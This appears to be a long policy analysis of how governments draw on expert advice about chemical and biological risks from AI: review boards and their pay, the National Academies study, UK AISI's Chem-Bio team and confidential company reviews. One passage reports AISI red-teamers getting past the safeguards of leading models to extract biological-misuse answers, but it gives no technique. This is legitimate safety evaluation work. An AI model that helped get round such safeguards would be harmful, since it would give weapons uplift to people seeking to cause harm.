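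Outside scientists will have a role in a new review body that will examine laboratory proposals before agencies fund them. The government gave itself 90 days to set up the body. The policy lists the expertise it should have, from molecular biology and clinical medicine to cybersecurity, law enforcement and ethics. AI is not on the list, though the body can add other fields. The body must provide its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, but the policy doesn't specify whether the names will be public. In 2023 GAO recommended that the health department tell the public more about who reviewed risky pathogen research and what expertise they had, but the department had not done so by December 2025.

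The new body will advise on experiments one at a time, normally within 90 days. It could build up useful knowledge of which designs made on computers are dangerous enough to matter in a laboratory. But the policy does not require it to share that knowledge with the people who write guidance for AI developers, and its annual public report must omit anything that might compromise security.

### What a paid committee would cost

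A standing committee on chem-bio AI models would need chemists, biologists and AI researchers who can commit more than a few hours. The figures below are illustrative and don't come from any proposal. They assume 15 members who each work 12 days a year, with four days of in-person meetings, four of online meetings and four of reading and drafting.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
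| Members' pay | 15 members × 12 days × $750 | $135,000 |
| Travel | 15 members × 2 trips × $1,500 | $45,000 |
| Staff | 2 full-time staff × $255,000 | $510,000 |
| Total | | $690,000 |

The daily rate is close to the level IV ceiling. The staff figure comes from the NIH grant council's renewal notice, which lists one year of staff support at $255,456. On these assumptions, members' pay makes up about a fifth of the total, and an unpaid committee would still cost $555,000. The National Biodefense Science Board's charter implies a much lower staff cost, around $115,000 for each full-time employee. At that rate, the total falls to about $410,000 and members' pay rises to a third. Security clearances and secure meeting rooms would add to either total.

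Standing US advisory boards vary widely in budget and pay. PolicyRisk's *FDA Science Board Gets Another Routine Extension* gives a budget of $97,121 a year for the board that advises the Food and Drug Administration on science, including $11,170 in payments to members. PolicyRisk's *Army Science Board Gets Another Spin on the Advisory Carousel* (2026) reports about $3.3 million a year for the Army's board. Pay can be close to token. The NIH grant council expected to pay three members from outside government $800 each for the year, or $2,400 in total.

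### Whether to pay advisers

The best reason to pay board members is that, as with open calls, the people who have recently run the experiments or trained the models are often the ones who can least afford to work for nothing. A tenured professor can often count serving on a federal board as part of the job, and a large company may be willing to lend an employee for a few days. Without pay, a board is likely to be weighted towards senior academics and companies with an interest in the outcome.

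Pay also changes what an agency can reasonably ask of members. An official can expect a paid member to read 200 pages before a meeting and deliver a draft by a set date. It is harder to expect this of volunteers, and the designated federal officer may end up relying on whoever has a free week. Guidance on AI goes out of date within months, so slow drafting would do more damage here than in most fields.

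One objection to paying advisers is that they may grow reluctant to criticise the agency that pays them. This worry is reasonable for someone who depends on the income, but few established scientists would depend on $9,000 a year, the most that a member would earn in the example above. An academic biologist is more likely to worry about research grants, which can come from the same department and are worth far more, and leaving advisers unpaid does not remove that worry.

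Unpaid board members also have to complete ethics paperwork, which weakens it as an objection to paying them. Applicants to the National Biodefense Science Board, for example, must disclose their finances even though the post is unpaid. An agency could avoid the forms by appointing people to represent an industry or another interest group, because ethics law treats such representatives differently from independent experts. But a representative's job is to argue for their side, which makes them poorly suited to judging whether a test result is sound.

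Cost is a fair objection to paying members if the agency has no money for staff. An unpaid committee with two good assistants would probably achieve more than a paid one with nobody to prepare its papers. In the example, the two staff cost nearly four times as much as the 15 members.

It is unclear whether pay changes who serves, and the evidence from the two biosecurity boards is inconclusive. The NSABB has a budget for paying members and about 20 empty seats, but the health secretary makes the appointments, so the vacancies are weak evidence of whether scientists would accept. The call for members of the unpaid board could be more informative if the department published how many people applied and what kinds of jobs they held. The European Union has chosen to pay the experts on its scientific panel, which may eventually provide a comparison.

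A modest daily rate seems worth trying for a committee on chem-bio AI, mainly because it would cost little compared with the staff. It could determine whether a younger scientist joins, since they would otherwise go unpaid for 12 days, though it might make no difference to a professor at a rich university.

### How secure the members are

Pay matters less to an adviser's independence if officials can remove the adviser at any time, as they usually can. Under the rules that FindLaw reproduces, committee members serve "at the pleasure of the appointing or inviting authority" unless a statute or another founding document provides otherwise, so officials can end a three-year appointment early.

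Begley and Morgan (2014) reported for Reuters that an official had emailed NSABB members that year to say that a new group would replace them, adding that this "may come as welcome news!" NIH called it routine rotation and pointed out that it had renewed the departing members' terms several times. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who lost his seat, called it a "bizarre time to eliminate all institutional memory". Boards do need new people, but Imperiale's objection also had merit, because a few months later the government paused its funding for gain-of-function experiments and turned to the board for advice.

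On 24 April 2026, all 22 members of the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation (NSF) and advises the president and Congress, received emails ending their appointments immediately. According to Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration*, the White House gave no explanation. Members serve staggered six-year terms, which are meant to prevent the whole board from changing at the same time. The board was due to meet on 5 May, and members said it was about to release a report on the United States losing scientific ground to China. Some of them suspected that the administration wanted to make way for a new director's advisers, or to keep the board from lobbying Congress over the budget. The White House has not confirmed either theory.

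The board's duties include approving the foundation's budget, but its chair, Victor McCrary, said that even before the dismissals, foundation leaders had instructions not to share spending plans with it. The administration had also abolished 14 NSF advisory committees in 2025. In *FASEB Issues Statement Commenting on Dismissal of National Science Board*, Zeitzer (2026) wrote for a federation of biology societies that the foundation had lost most of its outside advisory support.

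The other 2026 case tested whether FACA gives any protection. In 2025 the administration had dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises on the national vaccine schedule, and Kennedy appointed new ones. The American Academy of Pediatrics and five other medical groups sued. In March 2026 a federal judge ruled that Kennedy had probably violated the act's balance requirement when he appointed 13 members, and blocked their appointments. Scientific American's *Influential vaccine advisory panel may be ‘disbanded’ after lawsuit* reported that the ruling effectively stalled the committee's work. The health department expected a higher court to overturn the ruling. Robert Malone, the committee's former vice chair, said officials were considering dissolving the committee and forming a new one, which he thought would be faster than an appeal.

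The ruling was preliminary, but it shows that outsiders can use the balance requirement to stop a cabinet secretary from filling a committee with people who share one view. The same kind of challenge could be useful if an administration filled an AI committee with employees of the largest developers or with their fiercest critics. However, blocking the new appointments left the country without a working vaccine committee and did not by itself reinstate the 17 people who had lost their seats.

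Statutes require both biosecurity boards to exist, so the health secretary cannot simply abolish them. But the secretary chooses their members and can weaken either board by leaving seats empty, without dismissing anyone.

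## The National Academies study of AI in the life sciences

A government that wants a careful answer to one question can commission a report instead of maintaining a standing board. US agencies often turn to the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, private non-profit institutions operating under a charter Congress granted in 1863. Their most formal product is the consensus study, in which a temporary committee agrees on findings and outside reviewers examine the draft before release.

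Executive Order 14110 called for a study of AI and biosecurity, which the Department of Defense commissioned from the National Academies. The resulting report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), appeared more than sixteen months after the order, which President Trump had by then revoked.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs the executive order |
| 14 June 2024 | The committee meets for the first time, in private |
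| 21 June 2024 | The sponsors explain the task in a public session |
| 13–14 August, 27 September and 1 October 2024 | Outside experts speak to the committee in public |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes the order |
| 7 March 2025 | The committee holds its 21st and last numbered meeting |
| 14 March 2025 | Date on the news release announcing the report |
| 2 April 2025 | The committee presents the report in an online briefing |

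### Setting the task

At the start of a study, staff and board members work with the sponsor to write a formal statement of task defining the question and to settle the study's length and cost, according to the National Academy of Engineering, one of the three academies. A governing committee must then approve the plan. It often asks for changes and occasionally rejects a study. The sponsor has most of its influence during this planning stage. Afterwards, according to a National Academies description of the rules, it cannot veto members of the study committee or sit in on deliberations, and it sees no findings until the outside review is over.

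The committee was asked to study AI tools trained on biological data and whether they could help someone design a transmissible agent capable of causing an epidemic or pandemic, so chemical weapons were outside its scope. It also left out general-purpose chatbots, except to consider how they might one day run biological tools for their users. NIST had made nearly the opposite choice in its misuse guidelines, so the study could have supplied what they lacked, but neither document covers in much detail how the two kinds of model might work together.

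On 21 June 2024, two deputy assistant secretaries of defense and an official from the National Security Council explained the task to the committee. According to the National Academies report, the sponsors wanted a balanced account of benefits and risks. The public part of the meeting lasted an hour. According to the agenda, the committee then had half an hour in private to start discussing its outline.

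The Defense Department supported the study through an Army Research Office contract, and the National Academy of Sciences also supported it. The front matter of the National Academies report gives the contract's number but not its value.

### A separate law for the Academies

A federal officer controls the meetings of an ordinary advisory committee, but in December 1997 Congress set almost the opposite rule for the Academies. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements relating to National Academy of Sciences*, an agency may not use advice from a committee that an academy created under an agreement with an agency if any federal agency or officer actually managed or controlled the committee. The agency would lose the use of a report it had paid for, so officials have a good reason not to interfere.

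The agency also cannot use the advice if the Academy breaks certain rules on openness and appointments. The Academy must publish the names and short biographies of the people it plans to appoint, and let the public comment. It must ask each of them about relevant conflicts of interest and make its "best efforts" to exclude anyone who has one, unless the conflict is unavoidable and the Academy promptly discloses it. The committee must also be fairly balanced, but the Academy decides what balance means for the task. That discretion would probably make it harder to win a case like the one over the federal vaccine committee.

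The National Academies' *Provide Comments on a Project* describes committee appointments as provisional at first, with 20 calendar days for the public to comment on them. Someone might object, for instance, that a committee has no virologist, or that all its members want to restrict the technology. People can also comment at any later point in the study and request copies of any written material outsiders have given the committee.

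### Who served, and on what terms

Michael Imperiale and Lynda Stuart co-chaired the 12-member committee. Imperiale is a virologist who had protested when he lost his seat on the government's biosecurity board in 2014. Stuart, an immunologist, was then executive director of the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington. The other members included four computer scientists, a specialist in highly dangerous viruses, a bioethicist and the head of informatics at a federal genome laboratory. This mix of expertise suited the subject much better than the biosecurity board's did.

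Several members had ties to companies with a stake in the subject. The biographies in the National Academies' *Assessing and Navigating Biosecurity Concerns and Benefits of Artificial Intelligence Use* show that Heidi Howard led Google DeepMind's testing of language models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Ethan Jackson ran Microsoft's AI platform for biosecurity and was lead author on the company's response to the executive order on AI and biological threats. Patrick Boyle was chief scientific officer of Ginkgo Bioworks. Gigi Gronvall, of the Johns Hopkins centre that answered NIST's open calls, had spent about ten days as an expert research participant for OpenAI that spring. Alexander Titus had led biotechnology policy at the Defense Department, which sponsored the study.

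The biographies do not label any of these ties as a conflict of interest, and not all of them would count as one. National Academies policy treats a conflict as unavoidable only when the Academies cannot find anyone else who has the expertise, is available and has no conflict. The study excluded chatbots, so Howard's own work was mostly outside its scope, but her employer also makes AlphaFold, which the committee discussed at length. The reason to accept such ties is that few people outside the companies have tested a frontier model for weapons risk.

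Members of these committees all serve without pay, according to a 2016 National Academies statement, and the Academies' current principles still describe the roughly 6,000 experts who help each year as volunteers. The committee for this study met almost every week from July to early November 2024, usually for an hour. The dates and times on the project page add up to about 26 hours of short meetings and four days of longer sessions, not counting reading or drafting.

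Established scientists will evidently do this work without pay, which weakens the case for paying advisers, at least when the task has an end date and carries the Academies' name. But none of the 12 was a postdoctoral researcher or a student. Lack of pay may have had little to do with that, because the Academies look for people with a track record.

### What happened in public and in private

The law requires committees to hear outside speakers in public unless the session would reveal protected material. Members can deliberate in private, but the Academy must publish a brief summary of each closed meeting that lists the attendees and the topics discussed. The National Academies agenda for 13 August 2024, for example, had the committee meet alone at 8:30, hear speakers from 9:30 to 4:00, and meet alone again until 6:00.

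The speakers that day included John Jumper of Google DeepMind and David Baker of the University of Washington, who shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry later that year for protein structure prediction and protein design. The agendas in the National Academies report also list virologists, specialists in large computers and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with severe risks from AI. It would have been hard to attract all of these people through an open call, though Baker was easier to find because he came from the institute that Stuart ran.

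Jason McLellan, a structural biologist whose earlier work had helped make the COVID-19 vaccines possible, told the National Academies committee in a live session about vaccine researchers who wanted to use AlphaFold 3 against mpox. The model's developers had planned to block work on certain viral sequences, and the block also stopped the vaccine team, who got access after several weeks. The committee used the episode to argue that screening users and their requests produces false alarms that can delay beneficial research. Several NIST respondents had debated restricted access in general terms, and McLellan's testimony added a specific case in which it had delayed research.

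Because the study was open, the committee saw no classified information. It described its report as a review of what the models could do, not a threat assessment, and therefore did not address who might be trying to build a biological weapon. The committee judged risk using a framework from the Academies' 2018 study of synthetic biology, which Imperiale had chaired and on which Boyle and Gronvall had also served. The framework covers how usable a technology is, how well the product would work as a weapon, what an attacker would need, and what could reduce the harm.

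Nine outside reviewers then read the draft, including Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, and Filippa Lentzos of King's College London. Reviewers work anonymously until the report appears. They check whether the evidence supports the conclusions and whether the committee has done what it was asked to do without going beyond it. The committee must respond to every comment but need not agree, and separate monitors decide whether its responses are adequate. The reviewers do not endorse the conclusions or see the final version. Drafts and comments stay confidential even after publication, so outsiders can't compare versions as they could with NIST's guidelines.

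### Three ways to misuse the tools

The committee tried to isolate what AI adds to abilities that biologists already had, and called this addition ∆AI. Engineering biologists work in a cycle of designing, building, testing and learning from the results. The committee found that AI helps most with design and also helps with interpreting data. It helps much less with building and testing, where someone still has to make a physical product and find out whether it works.

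The committee then considered three harmful uses of AI. The simplest was designing toxins and other single molecules, which existing tools could already do. Some of these designs might also get past the screening of DNA orders. The harm would probably be local, so this use was strictly outside the committee's task, which was about pandemics, but the committee thought it worth including.

Modifying an existing pathogen to make it more harmful was a harder problem. AI tools might model a few features related to virulence, or how severe a disease the pathogen causes. But virulence depends on many interacting parts and on evolutionary pressures, and the committee judged that the available data were too limited to model it well.

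The committee's firmest conclusion was that no available tool could design a virus from scratch, or de novo, and that no known dataset could train such a tool. It added that this ability, if developed, would bring the largest increase in the risk of an epidemic or pandemic.

Much of the report is about benefits, as the sponsors had asked. In 2020 researchers needed about six weeks after the release of the COVID-19 virus's genetic sequence to publish the structure of its spike protein, the main target for vaccines. The committee expected that a model could now predict the structure of a similar protein in hours. It also noted, in defenders' favour, that an antibody is a single protein and fairly easy to make once designed, while a whole virus is far more complex. But the same reasoning applies to toxins, many of which are also single proteins.

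The National Academies' recommendations follow from this balance. Agencies should keep paying for research on infectious agents, fund AI design of vaccines and treatments, and prepare a partnership with industry that can start work quickly in an emergency. They should also treat biological databases as strategic assets and build new ones for training AI. One recommendation deals directly with misuse.

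### Watching the data

The National Academies study recommended that the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute develop an "if-then" strategy. Officials would decide in advance which developments matter and what action each should trigger. They would then track those developments against benchmarks and begin a risk assessment when one passed a threshold.

Unusually, the committee wanted officials to start by watching the training data, because a biological model can only learn what its data contain and good biological data take years of laboratory work. The data are therefore a leading indicator that changes before a dangerous ability appears, whereas tests of a finished model find the ability only after it exists. AlphaFold, for example, learned from the structures of about 200,000 proteins that experimenters had worked out and deposited in a public database. Anyone following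 that database could have known that the data needed for such a model were accumulating.

The committee gave four examples, two about datasets and two about models.

| If | Then |
|---|---|
| Researchers find clear links between viral sequences and virulence | Test whether AI models can predict or design virulence |
| Good datasets connect the genetic family trees of viruses with records of outbreaks | Check for new models of how viruses spread that could help design threats |
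| AI models infer from pathogen sequences how pathogens cause disease and spread | Watch for attempts to make existing pathogens more harmful or transmissible |
| AI models can predictably generate a new virus that is able to replicate | Assess the risk of weapons development |

A University of Virginia blog post, *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), praised the idea as pragmatic because it avoids blanket restrictions based on hypothetical future risks. This is an advantage because scientists who disagree about what AI will be able to do in five years might still agree on what to check if a given dataset appears. The strategy also requires little of researchers until something has happened, which may be why a committee that included both company scientists and biosecurity specialists could agree on it. Unlike the Johns Hopkins centre in its response to NIST, the committee did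 not ask for controls on access to sensitive data.

The committee set no thresholds and acknowledged that nobody has a method for calculating how much data a model needs. The phrase "clear associations" between sequences and virulence could describe a single strong paper or a decade of work. Someone would have to decide what counts, which requires a scarce combination of expertise in biology and machine learning. The committee had assembled that expertise, but its members dispersed afterward.

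Officials can also monitor only the data they know about. The committee considered only publicly available biological data, but a company or a foreign laboratory could build a private collection. Public data can also take on new significance without anyone collecting more. For example, the researchers who retrained Evo 2 on harmful human viruses used existing sequences, so officials looking for new datasets could have missed the retraining.

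Elsewhere in the report, the committee urged agencies to study how infectious agents work and to publish well-organised data for training AI. If they succeed, they will produce some of the datasets in the left-hand column of the table. The committee recognised this tension and suggested weighing benefit against risk, but did not say who should do this or when. A workable approach would probably be for the agency that funds a dataset to assess it before collection starts. EBRC and the Johns Hopkins centre had both supported similar early review for models.

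### What the two bodies did with the advice

Neither the Defense Department nor the AI Safety Institute had to reply to the recommendation. The special section of law restricts which advice an agency may use but does not require it to use any. The recommendation also reached the institute at a bad time. NIST had published the second draft of its misuse guidelines two months earlier, so the report cannot have influenced that draft. Three months after the report came out, the institute had a new name and new priorities.

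Officials acted before the committee finished its work. In a national security memorandum of October 2024, they told the institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models, including tests of whether the models could speed up the development of biological weapons, and to issue guidance on measuring such capabilities. They also asked the Department of Energy to set up a pilot project for classified testing. The committee, which had no access to classified material, finished five months later.

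Some later federal steps resemble the committee's advice. The interagency group in the July 2026 research policy has a similar monitoring job, but no list of triggers. The committee had also concluded that DNA screening needed more research, including on how AI could improve it. The Congressional Research Service describes a NIST project that works with outside groups to improve screening standards and looks for ways to reduce the risks of AI design tools. The November 2026 screening policy also told NIST to write the standards and test methods. The Academies deserve only a small share of the credit, because many others, including DNA suppliers, had been asking for better screening.

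The same overview, updated in November 2026, covers federal policy on AI and biosecurity but doesn't mention an if-then strategy. This omission is weak evidence about what the two bodies did, because the overview is only a few pages long and a strategy for monitoring dangerous data might well be classified. The committee's advice on data has a clearer parallel in a Senate bill that would direct NIST to set standards for making certain biological datasets ready for AI models. The bill concerns the usefulness of data, so misuse would need separate attention.

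### Sixteen working viruses

A 2025 preprint by King and colleagues soon tested the finding on designing viruses from scratch. It reported 16 working AI-designed genomes of bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and was published in *Science* in August 2026. Brian Hie, who had written the committee's commissioned background paper on AI models, was a co-author.

On one reading, the result made the committee's finding out of date within months. The committee had written that no available tool could design a virus de novo, and a bacteriophage is a virus. In the news release *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*, Fuller (2025) made the broader claim that no available tool could design "a novel virus", which is a lower bar than designing one from scratch. The result also casts some doubt on the committee's statement that no known dataset could train a model for this job, because genome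 models trained on sequences that biologists already had were good enough to design a bacteriophage. If data are the leading indicator, the warning sign already existed when the committee was writing.

The other reading is that King and colleagues did something different and easier, because they used a known bacteriophage as a template for their new genomes. The committee was concerned with agents that could cause an epidemic in people. In its summary, it attributed the limits of current tools to their poor ability to predict how a virus causes disease and spreads. A bacteriophage that kills bacteria in a dish does not have to get past a human immune system or pass from one person to another. Chan and colleagues noted in their review that nobody had published a comparable result for a human pathogen by September 2026.

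The report's phrase "no available tool" now gives an outdated idea of what AI can do with whole viral genomes. But the committee was reassured mainly because nobody has the data to model human disease and transmission well, and King and colleagues' bacteriophage result does not refute that. Their result also supports the committee's point that laboratory work is needed, since they had to make and test the genomes to learn which ones worked.

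The if-then strategy has held up better than the finding. Its last example concerns models that can "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", and it does not require the virus to infect people. Whether 16 successes make the method predictable is debatable and depends partly on how many designs failed. An agency that had adopted the strategy would still have had a clear reason to begin an assessment in 2025, before anyone did the same with a human virus.

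The National Academies' principles rule out revising or withdrawing a reviewed report because the science has moved on, though they allow minor factual corrections soon after publication and new studies of old topics. This protects the record from political pressure. It also means that anyone who writes guidance from the report on AI in the life sciences has to check its claims about AI against newer evidence, and should give the date of any claim they repeat.

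### A study for vaccine funders

In late 2026 a new National Academies committee was working on a related study, *Strengthening Preparedness Against Novel Biological Threat Agents Enabled Through Artificial Intelligence*. Its sponsor is CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that funds vaccine development. The first study mainly examined whether AI tools could create a new threat. This one concentrates on how to develop vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests against such a threat, and its recommendations are for the organisations that fund and develop them.

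The scope is wider in one useful respect, because it includes large language models as well as specialised biological tools. The task also calls for strategies to manage misuse, including guidance for developers on preventing misuse and on the circumvention of safeguards. That part could interest people who write government guidance, though they are not the intended readers. The committee will hold at least one workshop before it reports. Two staff members from the 2025 report, including its study director, are leading the project, so some experience from the first study will carry over.

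The special section of the law covers committees that the Academies create under an agreement with a federal agency. CEPI is not a federal agency, so as the law is worded, the rules on public comment, conflicts of interest and open meetings would not apply to a study that CEPI alone pays for. The Academies put all their reports through outside review and may follow the other rules by choice. Their independence matters as much here as it did with the Defense Department, because a vaccine funder has an obvious interest in being told that vaccines deserve more money. Stuart, who co-chaired the first study, also sat on CEPI's scientific advisory committee.

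However, a funder can act on advice more easily than the Defense Department and a renamed AI institute could. If the new committee recommends safeguards for AI models used in vaccine research, CEPI could make them a condition of its grants. This would apply only to developers CEPI funds, and most makers of biological AI models do not work on vaccines for CEPI.

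## Scientists hired into British and American AI institutes

The National Academies committee disbanded after nine months of work, so it could not update its findings when researchers made working AI-designed viral genomes. A government that employs its own scientists can have them work on each new model as it appears. Britain does this at UK AISI. The United States has a smaller institute that borrows specialists from other agencies and pays contractors for the rest.

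### Britain's Chem-Bio team

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It says it has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Companies let it test leading models before release. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

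The Chem-Bio team at Britain's AI Security Institute studies how AI could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, and whether safeguards would prevent it. A 2026 job advert, *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, describes a team of virologists, bacteriologists, machine-learning researchers, software engineers, behavioural scientists and specialists in biosecurity and weapons policy. The advert does not mention chemists, though some may work there under other job titles.

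The new virologist will help design tests, write the scoring rules and interpret the results. An important part of the job is distinguishing a model's scientifically meaningful answers from those that only sound plausible. Applicants must know enough to argue with machine-learning researchers about what counts as good evidence, though they don't need to be researchers in that field. The institute checks their knowledge with a take-home test, which one of its specialists then discusses with them.

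Most offers are between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. Base pay goes no higher than £74,605, and a technical allowance makes up the rest, nearly half the salary at the top of the range. A virologist in the middle band would earn about £110,000 and cost about £128,000 with pension contributions, or $171,000 at the exchange rate of October 2026. The illustrative US committee described earlier would get 180 days of work from its 15 members for $135,000. The virologist would work a little over 200 days, so the cost per day is similar. The virologist would know the tests thoroughly, while the committee members would bring a wider range of knowledge but each have much less time.

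The virologist must pass Developed Vetting, a demanding security check that typically requires about ten years' residence in the UK. This will rule out many foreign scientists in British laboratories, but it gives the institute staff who can work with classified material. The institute's partners include the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the intelligence agencies, so its scientists may be able to learn who is trying to build weapons and what skills they have. The National Academies committee had no access to that kind of information.

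### Where the findings go

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes three ways its staff try to influence others. They brief officials and national security agencies in Britain, the United States and other countries. They turn findings into recommended practices, which they encourage developers and governments to adopt. They also tell developers directly when they find a dangerous capability or a weak safeguard.

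Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser, so she can tell the Prime Minister about a worrying result without waiting for a committee to meet. Outsiders may never learn what she said or what the Prime Minister did about it.

The institute's influence on developers is slightly easier to see. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes how staff tried to get past the safeguards on two leading models released six months apart. With the first model, an expert needed ten minutes and a publicly known technique to get answers to requests about biological misuse. The second took more than seven hours and a new technique. Several companies had added layers of protection in the meantime, but staff still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. The institute works with companies on such protections,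 but the published results don't show how much of the improvement came from its work and how much from the companies' own efforts.

The report does not name the two models, so readers cannot tell whose safeguards failed in ten minutes. The institute also withholds the details of its high-risk test questions to avoid helping attackers. Its research agenda covers its work on cyberattacks and crime at some length but omits its work on dual-use science. Withholding these details is a reasonable way to handle information hazards, but outside chemists and biologists can criticise little beyond the team's general approach.

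### What the team found about novices

The Trends Report, published in December 2025, covers models released up to October of that year. It combines tests of models alone with studies of people using them.

| Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answering more than 280 open-ended biology questions | Specialists, mostly with doctorates, who scored 38% | Best models scored up to 60% higher, or about 61% |
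| Solving problems with biology experiments, in writing | Specialists, who scored 44% | Best models scored almost 90% higher, or about 83% |
| Writing a protocol for recovering a virus | Novices with only the internet | Novices with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol |
| Doing hard laboratory tasks | Not stated | Novices with a model "can succeed" |

A protocol is a set of step-by-step laboratory instructions. Viral recovery means producing a live virus from its genetic material, the process that the 153-person trial imitated. The AI Security Institute scores protocols on a ten-point scale, and a score below five means that at least one essential component is missing. Its scientists then tested selected protocols in a laboratory to check that the scores were meaningful. They do not claim that the novices carried out their own protocols.

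Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that a model made a non-expert "almost five times more likely" to write a feasible protocol. This confuses odds with probability. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would have been 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives about 1.2, a success rate of 54%, or 2.7 times the original rate. If half had succeeded, the rate with a model would have been 82%. The chapter on chemistry and biology does not give either group's success rate, so readers can't tell which example is closer.

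That chapter also omits the number of participants, but the result's confidence interval, 2.8 to 7.9, allows a rough estimate of the study's size. If this is the usual 95% interval from a simple comparison of two groups, the study needed at least about 260 protocols for an interval this narrow. So the study was probably not small, and the benefit is large even at the bottom of the range. If the internet group had a 20% success rate, for example, odds 2.8 times as high would mean a rate of 41%.

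The laboratory result is much harder to use. The institute says that novices with a language model succeeded at hard tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It does not say how many people took part, what they did or how often people without a model succeeded. Heavier users may have been more persistent or careful, which would have helped them even without the model.

This result is compatible with the trial of 153 novices, in which models gave no significant advantage, because some novices can succeed with a model even if just as many would have succeeded without one. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that only four people with a language model completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by the group that ran the trial, also stresses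 that the tasks were very hard.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND later studied transcripts of the trial participants' chats. According to Homeland Security Newswire, they found that the models often gave incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only reason participants failed. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, better models could quickly fix it, and the trial's results would no longer be reassuring. UK AISI could help settle this by publishing its comparison groups and success rates, which would reveal very little about how to make a virus. It has said it aims to release more of its laboratory research.

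The United States has done similar work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, part of the Department of Energy. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which employees with no laboratory experience had to insert a piece of DNA into *E. coli* bacteria and get them to make a small protein. Some had an AI reasoning model and others had only the internet. The task is harmless and routine in molecular biology, so it can be described publicly. The paper warns that such experiments can take months to plan and run, so even staff scientists can fall behind as models advance.

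### The science ministry's outside panel

In 2023 the ministry that houses UK AISI also set up a conventional advisory group, the Biosecurity Leadership Council. The government page *UK Biosecurity Leadership Council (closed)* lists 19 members, with the science minister as chair. Eight worked for companies, including GSK, AstraZeneca and Oxford Nanopore, and a ninth led the biotechnology industry's trade association. The only member from an AI company was Conor Griffin, a public policy researcher at Google DeepMind. Others came from universities, research institutes and biosecurity organisations, including Filippa Lentzos, who later reviewed the National Academies report.

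The council covered engineering biology, the design of new or altered biological systems. It was meant to give the government impartial advice on biosecurity risks and to help it agree on proportionate security practices with scientists and companies. Those aims can conflict, because a company that sells engineered organisms has an interest in what counts as proportionate. A minister chairing the council could hear the disagreement directly, but members might have been less blunt in front of someone whose department funds their field.

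On 9 January 2025 the ministry renamed the council the Engineering Biology Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel, dropping the word "biosecurity". A month later, the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Names are weak evidence of what either group does, but the changes may reflect a division of labour in which the institute handles threats from AI and the panel helps the engineering biology industry grow responsibly.

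The government's page does not identify any guidance that the council changed. It describes a "permanent feedback loop" between government, universities and industry, which suggests ongoing discussion rather than formal reports. The council may have improved documents that officials were drafting, but no published advice exists to compare with them. Many members had expertise that the Chem-Bio team may lack, in fields such as gene-edited livestock and industrial fermentation, so the institute would have had good reason to consult them.

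### How the United States built its capacity

When the American AI institute opened at NIST, the agency had long experience with measurement but little with biological weapons. Steph Guerra, who built up the institute's testing capacity, has since left. Congress gave the institute up to $10 million for the 2024 financial year, about a ninth of the current annual budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI.

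The US AI Safety Institute drew on other agencies for some of the expertise it lacked. In November 2024 NIST announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, chaired by the institute. The taskforce's first members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop tests together and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming in fields including chemical and biological security. This was a sensible arrangement because it let the institute's AI specialists use the Energy Department's laboratories and the Defense Department's knowledge of threats without the institute hiring those experts itself.

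Borrowing staff works only if the other agencies have people to lend. According to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), the New York Times reported in April 2026 that the administration had cut some biodefense funding and that key federal posts were empty. The plan to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House could worsen the shortage at NIST, even if it gives the officials more influence.

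The institute also buys expertise. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that SecureBio won a contract from it for biology research. The group's best-known product is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Experts who took parts of the test averaged 22%, while recent models scored between 55% and 61%. A contract lets a small institute use a test like this without hiring a team of virologists to write it, but the institute still needs someone who can judge the contractor's work.

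### Outsiders who read confidential evidence

In a third arrangement, between advising from outside and joining the staff, a company shows confidential evidence to an outside scientist. The scientist agrees to keep the details private and then publishes a judgement.

The public version of Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) omits trade secrets, unfinished analyses and details that could help an attacker. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that outsiders could clearly interpret companies' published results only for standard question sets. Companies disclosed too little about their other tests, which include studies with human experts and are often the most important, to show what the measured performance meant.

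In 2026 SecureBio reviewed one of the reports in which Anthropic assesses how dangerous its models are. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* cites SecureBio's work as a description of what a good review would need. The assessor should see all the non-public data behind the company's conclusion and get answers to follow-up questions. With that data and those answers, a reviewer can check whether the data support the conclusion and whether the public version omits anything that would change a reader's mind. The reviewer would still be limited to results from tests that the company chose and ran, and could not say what a better test would have found.

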